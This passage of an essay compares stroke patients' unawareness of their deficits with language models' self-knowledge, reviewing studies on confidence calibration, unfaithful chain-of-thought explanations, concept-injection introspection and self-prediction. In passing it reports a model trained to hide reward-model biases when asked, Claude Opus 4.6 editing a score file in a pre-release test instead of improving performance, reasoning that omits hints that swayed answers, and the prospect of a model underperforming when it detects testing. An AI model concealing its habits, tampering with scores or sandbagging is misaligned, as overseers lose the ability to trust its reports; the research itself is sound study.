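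In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the identical answer came from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence reduced the overconfidence without retraining. The relabelling cannot have given the models new information about the answer, because the words stayed the same. Similarly, in the physiotherapist experiment, patients with anosognosia acknowledged more of their paralysis when asked for someone else's view of it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes a practical version of the relabelling, in which a model reviews its work in a separate session, but does not measure whether this removes the blind spot.

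### Evidence from the strongest models

The results for leading 2026 models are better, though mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning, and others asked for the exact word at a given place in a book, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. The paper used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875.

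Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among the newest. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer had nearly equal Brier scores, but a Brier score rewards being right as well as knowing when one is right. The model answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by about 28%. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 with a constant confidence of 70.5%, so varying it improved the score by about half. The volunteer was therefore better at telling which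 answers to trust, but with only one volunteer, the comparison is no more than suggestive.

A model can be well calibrated on one kind of question and poorly calibrated on another. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence followed its accuracy fairly well on one set of questions. For example, it gave only 10% confidence to its answer on the number of New York subway stations. On a different set, it was 95% or 100% confident in all twelve answers, right or wrong.

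The newest models can also correct some of their own judgements. In *SIRIS* (2026), thirteen models decided whether a recommendation still held when the simulation behind it contained errors, and then reviewed their decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 31 wrong decisions and spoiled 10 correct ones. GPT-5.6 Terra fixed 17 and spoiled 15, a net gain of only two. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by accepting sound recommendations they had at first rejected. Review therefore helps some models, but changing many answers does not always mean that a model is finding its mistakes.

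Greater ability may even make the remaining mistakes harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a 2026 report by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do. This could happen even if stronger models have no less insight, because fewer of their errors may be careless slips that they can fix on a second look. Suppose a weak model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, 20 of them through slips, and a strong model gets 10 wrong, one through a slip. If both models fix all their slips, the weak one corrects half of its errors and the strong one a tenth, yet the weak model still has 20 wrong answers and the strong one has 9.

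## Do language models describe their own workings correctly?

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the model had not used it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how a model added 36 and 59, using a stand-in for the network built out of "features". Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 9, so the researchers could see which features contributed to the answer. They found two paths working in parallel. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimated a sum near 92. The other supplied the last digit, 5, because a number ending in 6 plus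 a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so together the two results give the right answer without carrying a 1.

The model's explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the explanation left out the rough estimate and included a step that does not appear in the traced calculation. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation that contained the follow-up question, and found the same features active.

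They attribute the mismatch to training, which adjusted the model's weights until its sums came out right and separately taught it to imitate the explanations of addition that people write. Nothing in that process requires the explanation to match the calculation. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the model did no better than an outsider, who would have guessed the same method without looking inside it.

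The example is a single sum, and the tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The stand-in also copies the original network imperfectly. But other models do not seem to add the way schoolchildren do either. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating that helix.

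In a second example, Claude wrote out its working before giving an answer. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the result was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the traced features showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written working changed to arrive at the new one. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 64, Claude calculated 8 whatever the user suggested.

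### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. To test whether this text mentions what influenced the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint toward a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account would mention the hint.

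In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that hints of this kind changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 openly available models and 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. Young also scored the same cases with a keyword search, sending the unclear ones to a panel of three other models.

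| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question marks this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

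The professor's opinion is the second least acknowledged hint in one column and the most acknowledged in the other. The keyword search counts any mention of a professor, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A model might mention the hint without acknowledging its influence, for example by writing that a professor favours B, saying that it will check for itself, and then finding other arguments for B.

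The rates also depend on how researchers word the hints. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of Young's hints, nearly twice the rate Chen's group found. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge probably accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed between the studies. Both studies show that hints often influence answers without the model acknowledging them, but neither gives a rate that would hold for other hints.

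Users who read only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. A keyword search found mentions of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, and a short reply leaves little room to explain what led to the choice.

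Two later studies show when unstated influence is most common. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) measures it as

f × (1 − v),

where f is the share of answers that follow a cue and v is how often the reasoning puts that choice into words. A model that follows half of the cues and says so 60% of the time scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. One that follows 5% and never says so scores only 0.05, although its reasoning is less informative. All 15 models in the study scored higher when the cue arrived in the output of a tool than when it was in the user's message, by between 0.03 and 0.21. The difference matters for agents, which get much of their information from tools.

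The other study, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), compared simple hints with complex ones that a model has to work out. All eleven models followed some simple hints without saying so, though some did this about ten times as often as others. They seldom did it with complex hints, except for Qwen3.5-122B. This is probably because the models had to work out complex hints in writing, which made the hints visible. Written reasoning is therefore most informative when the model cannot reach the answer without it, and a poor guide to simple influences that the model can act on without writing.

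### Is leaving out a hint the same as giving a false account?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as false ones. A network computes many things at once, so a few sentences cannot describe everything that affected an answer. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the switched answers as unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to the same reasoning texts.

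In one test, researchers replaced a model's whole reasoning text with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In the other test, they made the model unlearn one step of its reasoning at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the reasoning texts they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

These results show that the reasoning text influenced the answer, but text can do that without accurately describing how the model reached the answer. Claude's cosine of 0.8 would probably pass the first test, because the model needed it to arrive at 4, but it was still misleading about where the 4 came from.

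Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many answers to the same question. If n of them switched to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen answers mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For a hint from a professor, this chance came close to 0.9 for one model, Gemma-3-4B, with 16 answers. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

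Even when the chance that at least one of 16 answers mentions the hint is 0.9, most answers can leave it out. If each answer had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, but someone who read only one answer would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. With the other two models, the chance of at least one mention in 16 answers stayed below 0.5, and for hints in a tag or marked with black squares, extra answers barely raised it.

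An omission alone does not prove an account false, as Zaman and Srivastava argue, but it can make the account misleading. The model's account leaves out the professor, so it misleads a reader who wants to know why the model chose B. The shoppers' accounts were misleading in the same way because they left out the position of the stockings.

### Noticing an inserted concept

Researchers can check a model's report about an internal state if they put the state there themselves. Jack Lindsey, who led the addition study, introduced such a test in 2025 and describes it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The experimenter finds the pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as bread, and adds it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Having told the model that this may happen, the experimenter asks whether it detects an "injected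 thought" and, if so, what the thought is about.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time and almost never claimed to detect a thought when none had been added. Naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection, because adding a pattern for bread makes the model more likely to say "bread" even if it can't introspect. Saying "yes" when asked whether it detects a thought is better evidence, because the pattern for bread has no obvious connection with the idea that someone has tampered with the model.

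The failures resemble some of the human cases. In one reply, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When researchers inserted a concept at a late stage of processing, the model sometimes denied it, began to talk about it and only then reported it. Very strong insertions took over the whole reply. *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, Brodsky's article for IBM, reports that models also described imaginary sensations such as dust or light.

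Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism, mainly in the open model Gemma3-27B. They found "gate" features that make the model answer "no" by default. Many other features each respond to some kinds of disturbance, and together they can switch the gates off. When the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an insertion, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

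The ability to detect a thought accurately came from the later stages of training. The version of Gemma trained only to predict text claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of the trials without one and about 40% of the trials with one, so its reports didn't distinguish between them. In OLMo-3.1-32B, accurate detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, since earlier training to copy good replies had not been enough.

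Later training may also hide some of the ability to detect inserted concepts. When Macar's group removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection of weak insertions rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. In another experiment, they trained a single fixed set of numbers to add to the activations, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in that training, with no false alarms.

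Victor Godet raised the most serious objection. He found in another model that inserting a pattern makes "yes" more likely in general, even in reply to a question such as whether 1 + 1 is 3. The absence of false alarms does not rule this out, because the false-alarm trials have no insertion. Macar's group replies that a simple push towards "yes" should work in only one direction. They took pairs of concepts that the model could detect and inserted the difference between them in each direction. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs.

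That result rules out one simple push towards "yes", but a disturbance might still weaken the model's default "no" to any question, because many of the gates also respond to negative answers to other questions. Godet later found that a model did better than chance on a version of the test without yes-or-no answers, so his objection probably explains only part of the effect.

A model can also detect an insertion that it denies. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found clear signs of detection in the middle layers of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, but these signs faded in the final layers, just before the answer. The model reported the insertion 0.3% of the time by default and 39.9% of the time after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. This looks like the patients who deny their paralysis but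 respond slowly to words about it. The evidence is better here because the researchers could change what the model reported without changing what they had inserted.

None of these experiments tests whether models can report their ordinary processing. An inserted concept is a disturbance from outside, and a model could detect such disturbances without being able to describe how it adds two numbers.

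### Predicting oneself and naming trained habits

In *Looking Inward* (2025), Binder and colleagues asked models to predict their own behaviour, and trained other models on records of that behaviour to make the same predictions. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. Imitation of the training text cannot easily explain this, because the other models had learned from the correct answers. But a model might succeed by using the weights that produce its behaviour to work out what it would do, without storing a description of itself.

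Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models can describe some habits they learned in training. They trained a model on examples of insecure code that never described the code as insecure, and the model could then state, "The code I write is insecure." In the addition case, by contrast, the model could add but described its method wrongly. One possible reason for the difference is that a habit of writing insecure code affects many kinds of reply, including replies about the model itself, whereas the addition paths only have to produce a number.

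Training can also teach a model to conceal a habit. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to score well with an automatic judge that had known biases. The judge gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and when someone asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model said chocolate. The training had also penalised mentions of the biases, and the model did not disclose them when asked. Features connected with the biases were active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tried. The model's false or evasive self-reports came from training against true ones, so they have more in common with keeping a secret than with failing to notice.

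In 2025, Song, Hu and Mahowald found no sign that language models have special access to their own knowledge of grammar. They asked open models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and compared the judgements with the probabilities that the models assigned to those sentences. The judgements were often right, but they matched a model's own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Binder's group may have found an advantage because the models they compared were less similar. Most models also share the same knowledge of grammar, so a model can report little about its own that another model would get wrong.

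### Which internal states can a model put into words?

If only some of a model's internal states can reach its answers to questions about itself, accurate and false reports could exist side by side. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for patterns of activations that make the model likely to say a particular word at some later point, whatever the context. For each layer they calculated

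J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for those at the last layer. J measures how much a small change now would alter what the model is about to say or will say later, averaged over a thousand sample texts. Multiplying the current activations by J and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of what the model is disposed to talk about. The researchers call the set of patterns they found this way the J-space.

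The method selects patterns that influence speech, so the model should be expected to be able to talk about them. Changing the patterns gives stronger evidence. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, describes a test in which Claude had to think of a sport silently and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space before the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. Its report therefore depended on that internal state, as the definition of introspection in a language model requires.

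Another experiment showed what the J-space leaves out. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for Spanish with the one for French.

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

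After the swap, the model named the wrong language but could still write in the right one. The information that controlled its writing was intact but did not correct its report. P.S. was in a similar position when his left hand chose the shovel, but surgeons had cut the connection between the halves of his brain, whereas in Claude the separation seems to be normal.

The J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its contents, Claude could still write fluently and find facts in a passage, but it almost completely lost the ability to reason in several steps. If the paths for adding two small numbers lie outside the J-space, that could explain why the model in the addition study used them without being able to describe them. This remains a guess, because that study used an older model and a different method.

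A pattern can also be active in the J-space without appearing in the answer. In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. The pattern for "manipulation" was active while it typed the false values. The model could apparently have mentioned manipulation, but whether it does so depends on what it is asked and what its training has encouraged.

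The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary, and the researchers call it approximate and incomplete. Anthropic was studying its own models, though outsiders have examined the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) put several rounds of questions to Lindsey before writing their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and the report changed partly in response. Gurnee's group takes no position on whether Claude has experiences, and the results on self-report do not depend on the answer.

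### Confabulation or hallucination?

People usually call a language model's confident false statements "hallucinations". In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Smith, Greaves and Panch proposed in 2023 that "confabulation" would be a better word, because a model that invents a book title has not misperceived anything. Like a confabulating patient, the model produces fluent, plausible falsehoods with no apparent intention to deceive.

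Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that asking again may well produce a different one. A program can catch such errors by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. But the definition would probably exclude Claude's account of carrying the 1, which the model would likely repeat. It would also exclude a patient who insists every day that her clients are waiting.

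The clinical word "confabulation" is also hard to apply to language models. A model has not lost a memory system that once worked, and it is unclear whether a model can be aware or unaware of anything. Instead of requiring unawareness, a definition could require that no information about the falsehood reaches the answer, which researchers can test in a model, at least in principle.

The comparison with patients may be closer than it seems for one kind of factual error. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer the question" that are active by default, and that a familiar name suppresses them. If a name is familiar enough to suppress them but the model lacks the relevant facts, the model would probably invent an answer. Similarly, confabulating patients say "I don't know" when nothing comes to mind and make errors when something does.

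Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject both words. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, they use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that it fits because a language model is designed to produce convincing text. This describes the basic training well, but a system wholly indifferent to truth would not be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, as many models are.

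"Confabulation" fits false explanations of a model's own behaviour better than it fits invented facts. Kush Varshney of IBM uses it this way in Brodsky's article, to describe a model that makes up a reason for an output whose cause it cannot report. Claude's account of how it adds is a good example, provided that information about its real method could not have reached that account. The word would be wrong for the model that kept quiet about chocolate, because training had penalised it for telling the truth. A model that invents a book title has given a false answer about the world, which "error" or "fabrication" describes without suggesting a cause.

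## Which features of the human cases carry over to AI systems?

"Confabulation" fits some false statements by language models but not others. The comparison with anosognosia needs the same scrutiny, because anosognosia combines features that can occur separately, and a model may have one of them without the rest. The table lists eight features of the human cases, followed by two that concern the damage itself.

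"Carries over" means researchers have found the same pattern in models, whatever its cause. "In part" means models show the pattern, but it differs from the human one in a way that changes what to expect. "Unknown" means nobody seems to have run a test that would settle the question.

| Feature | In people | In language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capacity both acts and judges the act | Clear for some skills, disputed for movement | The same weights produce the answer and the report on it | Carries over |
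| A missing mismatch signal | No error signal when the arm stays still | No inner clock, for example, but models can read timestamps | In part |
| An outdated picture of oneself | The arm works as it did before the stroke | Apparent assumption of human abilities | In part |
| Evidence received but not used | Patients admit a failure, then predict success | Overconfidence survives a short run of failures | In part |
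| Gaps filled with plausible accounts | False memories and reasons | Textbook account of addition, invented running times | Carries over |
| Internal information that cannot be reported | Slow responses to words about paralysis | Activations reveal a change that the answer denies | Carries over |
| Unawareness limited to one ability | Patients deny one deficit and admit another | Confidence errors vary by subject, cause untested | Unknown |
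| Recovery through an outside view | A film of themselves helped a few patients | Some changes of viewpoint help while they last | In part |
| Damage to a self-monitor that once worked | Most theories assume it | No sign that models had a comparable one to lose | Does not |
| Disturbed bodily signals and emotion | Probably contribute | No body; a substitute for emotion is untested | Does not (body), unknown (emotion) |

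### Acting and judging with the same weights

The overlap between acting and judging fits language models better than stroke patients, because the same weights produce a model's answer and its report on that answer. Neurologists disagree about how far the two overlap in the brain. Berti's group suspected that the premotor areas do both. Hulbig concludes that self-monitoring works independently of the systems for action, because some patients can still plan movements but do not know that they are paralysed. These patients show only that planning can survive without awareness, not that the two are fully independent. The closest human parallel to the model is a student who breaks a grammar rule because they don't know it and can't spot the mistake for the same reason.

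A model uses the same weights to answer and to judge its answer, but a flaw in the answer does not necessarily spoil the judgement. Models often corrected an error in a user's message but missed the same error in their own reply, so they had the relevant knowledge and failed to apply it to their own work.

Time is a simple example of a missing signal. People have some sense of whether they have worked for a minute or an hour. A language model has no inner clock, and its speed depends on hardware that its input normally does not describe. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent models how long they had taken on tasks they had just finished. When the record of the work contained timestamps and similar cues, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without these cues, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable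 5.1. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short quiz questions.

A timestamp made up for the missing inner signal, but seeing a motionless arm seldom does this for a patient. However, a model may use a timestamp when someone asks about time and ignore it otherwise. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a study in which agents received timestamps and still failed to consider how old their information was when deciding whether to refresh it.

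### An old picture and a borrowed one

Patients with anosognosia seem to judge their affected arm by what it could do before the stroke. One of Kirsch and colleagues' patients failed to put on gloves but remained sure of being able to do it, explaining, "I just could not do it now," and adding that it would be no problem at home.

Jacob Pfau proposes a related explanation for language models in *A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies*. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, nearly all of it from people who can see well, use tools reliably and remember what happened yesterday. Pfau claims that models therefore act as if they had these abilities. He wants this to be the default explanation for surprising failures, such as a model insisting on a badly wrong answer about an image.

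In both the patient and the model, a large body of old evidence would then outweigh a few new failures. But the patient's evidence comes from decades of using that arm and gave an accurate picture until the stroke, whereas the model's evidence comes from other people's lives and never gave an accurate picture of the model. Pfau's own comparisons, with colour blindness and aphantasia (the inability to form mental images), fit the models better than a stroke does. People can have either condition for years without realising that they differ from others, until a specific test, such as a pattern of coloured dots, reveals it.

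Pfau also predicts that developers will have to correct the mistaken assumptions one ability at a time, by testing and training each one. He judged that Gemini 3 had mostly overcome the problem for vision but not for memory across conversations.

Estimates of working time are a useful test of Pfau's claim. Language models usually work much faster than people, so a model that assumes it has human abilities should overestimate how long its work will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict how long 68 tasks would take them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models underestimated the time, although they had also learned from human text.

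Garikaparthi's other results suggest that the models gave a stock answer. Asked afterwards how long a task had taken, OLMo3-7B guessed about 30 seconds when the real time was about 27, GPT-5 guessed about 32 when it was about 19, and GPT-4o guessed about 42 when it was about 8. OLMo3-7B, the slowest, looked well calibrated because the stock answer happened to be near the truth.

The newer models in *AgentTime* also overestimated how long tasks would take them, though by less. Across 222 tasks, each model's median forecast was 15 minutes, while the median real time was 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. In a preliminary study, the researchers asked models to forecast how long they and a skilled professional would take. Fable 5 forecast that the professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol about three times as long. The two forecasts would have matched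 if the models had assumed they work at human speed, so they make that assumption only partly, if at all.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that when researchers asked a model to write diary entries as itself, 24 of 25 described a human life, with details such as walks by a river or a jog through a park. The same model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies, usually with a stock phrase about being an AI language model. The paper explains both results by genre. People write diaries, and AI assistants deny being conscious, so the model says whatever about "I" the context makes likely. If so, the diary entries don't show that the model has a mistaken picture of itself, because it may have no stable picture at all. Patients with anosognosia also change their answers with the question, but their belief that a paralysed arm works survives much more rewording.

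Models may also take their picture of themselves from other AI systems. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, mention that DeepSeek and other models commonly answered "ChatGPT" when people asked what they were. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested such borrowing on a larger scale. They measured the behaviour of twelve models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) in nine evaluations. In one, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many school and university subjects, and then asked the models to predict these rates.

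| What the prediction came from | Average correlation with the model's real behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |

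The models did no better at predicting themselves than at predicting AI agents in general, which suggests that they relied on a rough theory of how AI assistants behave. Frontier models had no more insight into their own behavior than smaller ones. Pfau's claim concerns abilities such as vision and memory, which these evaluations did not cover. But for habits such as giving in to users, the models seem to rely on a borrowed picture of an AI assistant.

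Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's picture of itself can be out of date. They trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, which improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour. A retrained model therefore partly described the model it had been before, much as the patient with the gloves described life before the stroke.

Pfau's claim explains why a model would be wrongly confident about an ability, but not why it lacks the ability. It is also too easy to apply after the fact, since almost any surprising failure would fit. A stricter test would compare a model's confidence across abilities. Pfau's claim implies that the model will be overconfident where people do better, underconfident where it does better, and neither where they are equal, whereas ordinary overconfidence would appear in all three cases.

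A reply to Pfau extends the idea to misalignment, behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend. Some misalignment might come from a model acting as though it had an ability it lacks. This could explain a false claim to have finished a job, but it could hardly explain a model editing the file that holds its own score.

### Evidence without effect, and gaps with answers

The patients in the glove experiment admitted that an attempt had failed and then raised their forecast again. In the experiment with paid tasks, language models still expected to succeed more than half the time after eight results that should have corrected them. But eight results are few. If a model starts with an 80% estimate of success, held as firmly as if it rested on 20 earlier attempts, and then solves four of eight tasks, its correct new estimate is (16 + 4) / (20 + 8), or about 71%. It would still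 be overconfident without having ignored any of the results. Patients, by contrast, stay unaware through weeks of failure, which no reasonable starting belief could justify.

A longer run of tasks in one conversation would show whether models' estimates eventually fall to an accurate level. Even if they do, a conversation does not normally change the weights, so unless the system keeps a record, the model starts the next conversation with its original estimate. In this respect, it is more like an amnesic patient who forgets each failure than an anosognosic one.

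Models also fill gaps with plausible accounts, as in Claude's description of carrying the 1 and the running-time estimates. Without any time cues, Sol gave a number at once in all 46 of its answers. Astra first replied without a number in 29 of 46, and Fable 5.1 in 8, so the researchers had to ask again for a best estimate. Models therefore differ in how readily they confabulate, just as two patients with equally bad memories may differ in how often they admit ignorance.

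Researchers have also got a model to report an inserted concept that it had denied, which is better evidence of unreported information than patients' slow responses to certain words. Izawa and colleagues see a similar split between activations and answers in their quantized models, but that comparison is weaker because a probe can detect the rounding even if the model can't use that information. Researchers would need to show that the information affects the model's behaviour in some other way before calling it unreportable.

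### Unawareness limited to one ability

Bottini and colleagues treat selective unawareness as evidence that the brain monitors different functions separately. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, a review, describes a study by Jehkonen and colleagues of 57 patients with a right-hemisphere stroke. Ten were unaware of their spatial neglect but knew about their weakness, and two showed the reverse. The review also describes a study in which all 17 patients with neglect were unaware of it, although the right-brain-damaged patients as a group knew about their motor problems. The imbalance may mean that neglect is harder to notice than weakness, but the two patients with the reverse pattern are evidence that this is not the whole explanation.

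Izawa and colleagues compare selective unawareness with their trained models, which could name their bit-width but failed to recognise that they were abnormal. Selective unawareness requires two abilities, but naming the bit-width and recognising the abnormality concern a single impairment. The models therefore resemble a patient who reports a weak arm but denies being ill.

Models misjudge their ability in some subjects more than others. But an intact model that overestimates its skill in COBOL and judges its skill in Python accurately may do so only because COBOL is harder for it. To test for selective unawareness, researchers could damage a different ability in each of two copies of a model, for instance by disabling the components used for arithmetic in one and those used for translation in the other. Both copies and the intact model would predict their scores in both subjects before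 taking the tests.

Suppose the intact model expects 80% in each subject and achieves it, and the copy with damaged arithmetic achieves 30% in arithmetic and 80% in translation. If the copy still expects 80% in both, it has not detected the damage. If it expects 30% and 80%, it has. The crucial result would be copies that detect one kind of damage but miss another of the same size, which would suggest that the two abilities are monitored separately, as in Jehkonen's patients. The experiment would also show whether a damaged model keeps an outdated estimate of its abilities, which cannot be learned by asking it about its bit-width.

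### Seeing oneself from outside

Some patients with anosognosia acknowledged more of their disability when they took an outside view of themselves. LM changed her mind about her paralysis after watching a film of herself, and other patients admitted more when they answered as their physiotherapist would. In AI models, the results depend on the kind of outside view. Izawa's models gained nothing from seeing one of their own answers, but other models became less overconfident about an answer when it was presented as the user's.

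Blandfort and Pawar's results resemble those of the physiotherapist experiment. When a high rate of some behaviour would be harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. Asking about agents in general removed most of the understatement. A model might understate its faults because training has rewarded it for appearing harmless, in which case it resembles the patients only in its answers.

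Given the same record of a model's past behaviour, an outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also predicted the model's other behaviour better than the model itself did, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. Models gained no more from reading their own record than from reading another model's. Similarly, patients in the small schizophrenia trial who watched an actor improved about as much as those who watched themselves. The benefit may come from seeing a clear record of failures, regardless of whose they are.

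The two patients whose recovery researchers followed for weeks kept their awareness after the films. A model does not keep a comparable awareness unless someone retrains it or puts the record into every later conversation.

### A monitor that was never there

Izawa and colleagues think that language models "likely never developed" the monitoring that a stroke damages. Patients who recover regain this monitoring, so clinicians can reasonably look for a cue that restores it, but the same kind of cue may have nothing to restore in a model.

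Some AI models may have working forms of self-monitoring. Later training gave Gemma some ability to detect inserted concepts, though it apparently also suppressed part of that ability, and many models are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. If researchers could find the components that carry this confidence, they could disable them and leave the model's other abilities alone. That would be closer to a stroke than quantization is, because it would remove a monitor that had worked.

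Unlike neurologists, developers can compare a damaged model with an intact copy, but only if someone has kept one. The copy provides a standard only for performance, because a self-report that agrees with the intact copy's may still be false. Izawa's intact models, for example, misreported their own bit-width.

Izawa and colleagues suggest that a model could learn what its own activations normally look like and report any departure from that, instead of learning the traces of particular kinds of rounding. They think this might generalise better to unfamiliar damage, but they have not tried it. The ability to detect such changes could reveal tampering, since attackers can exploit quantization to get around a model's safety training. But a model that can recognise its own condition might also deliberately underperform when it detects that researchers are testing it.

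### A body that registers trouble

Emotion also seems to play a part in anosognosia, judging by the damage to the limbic system reported in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* and by the brief improvement that followed criticism.

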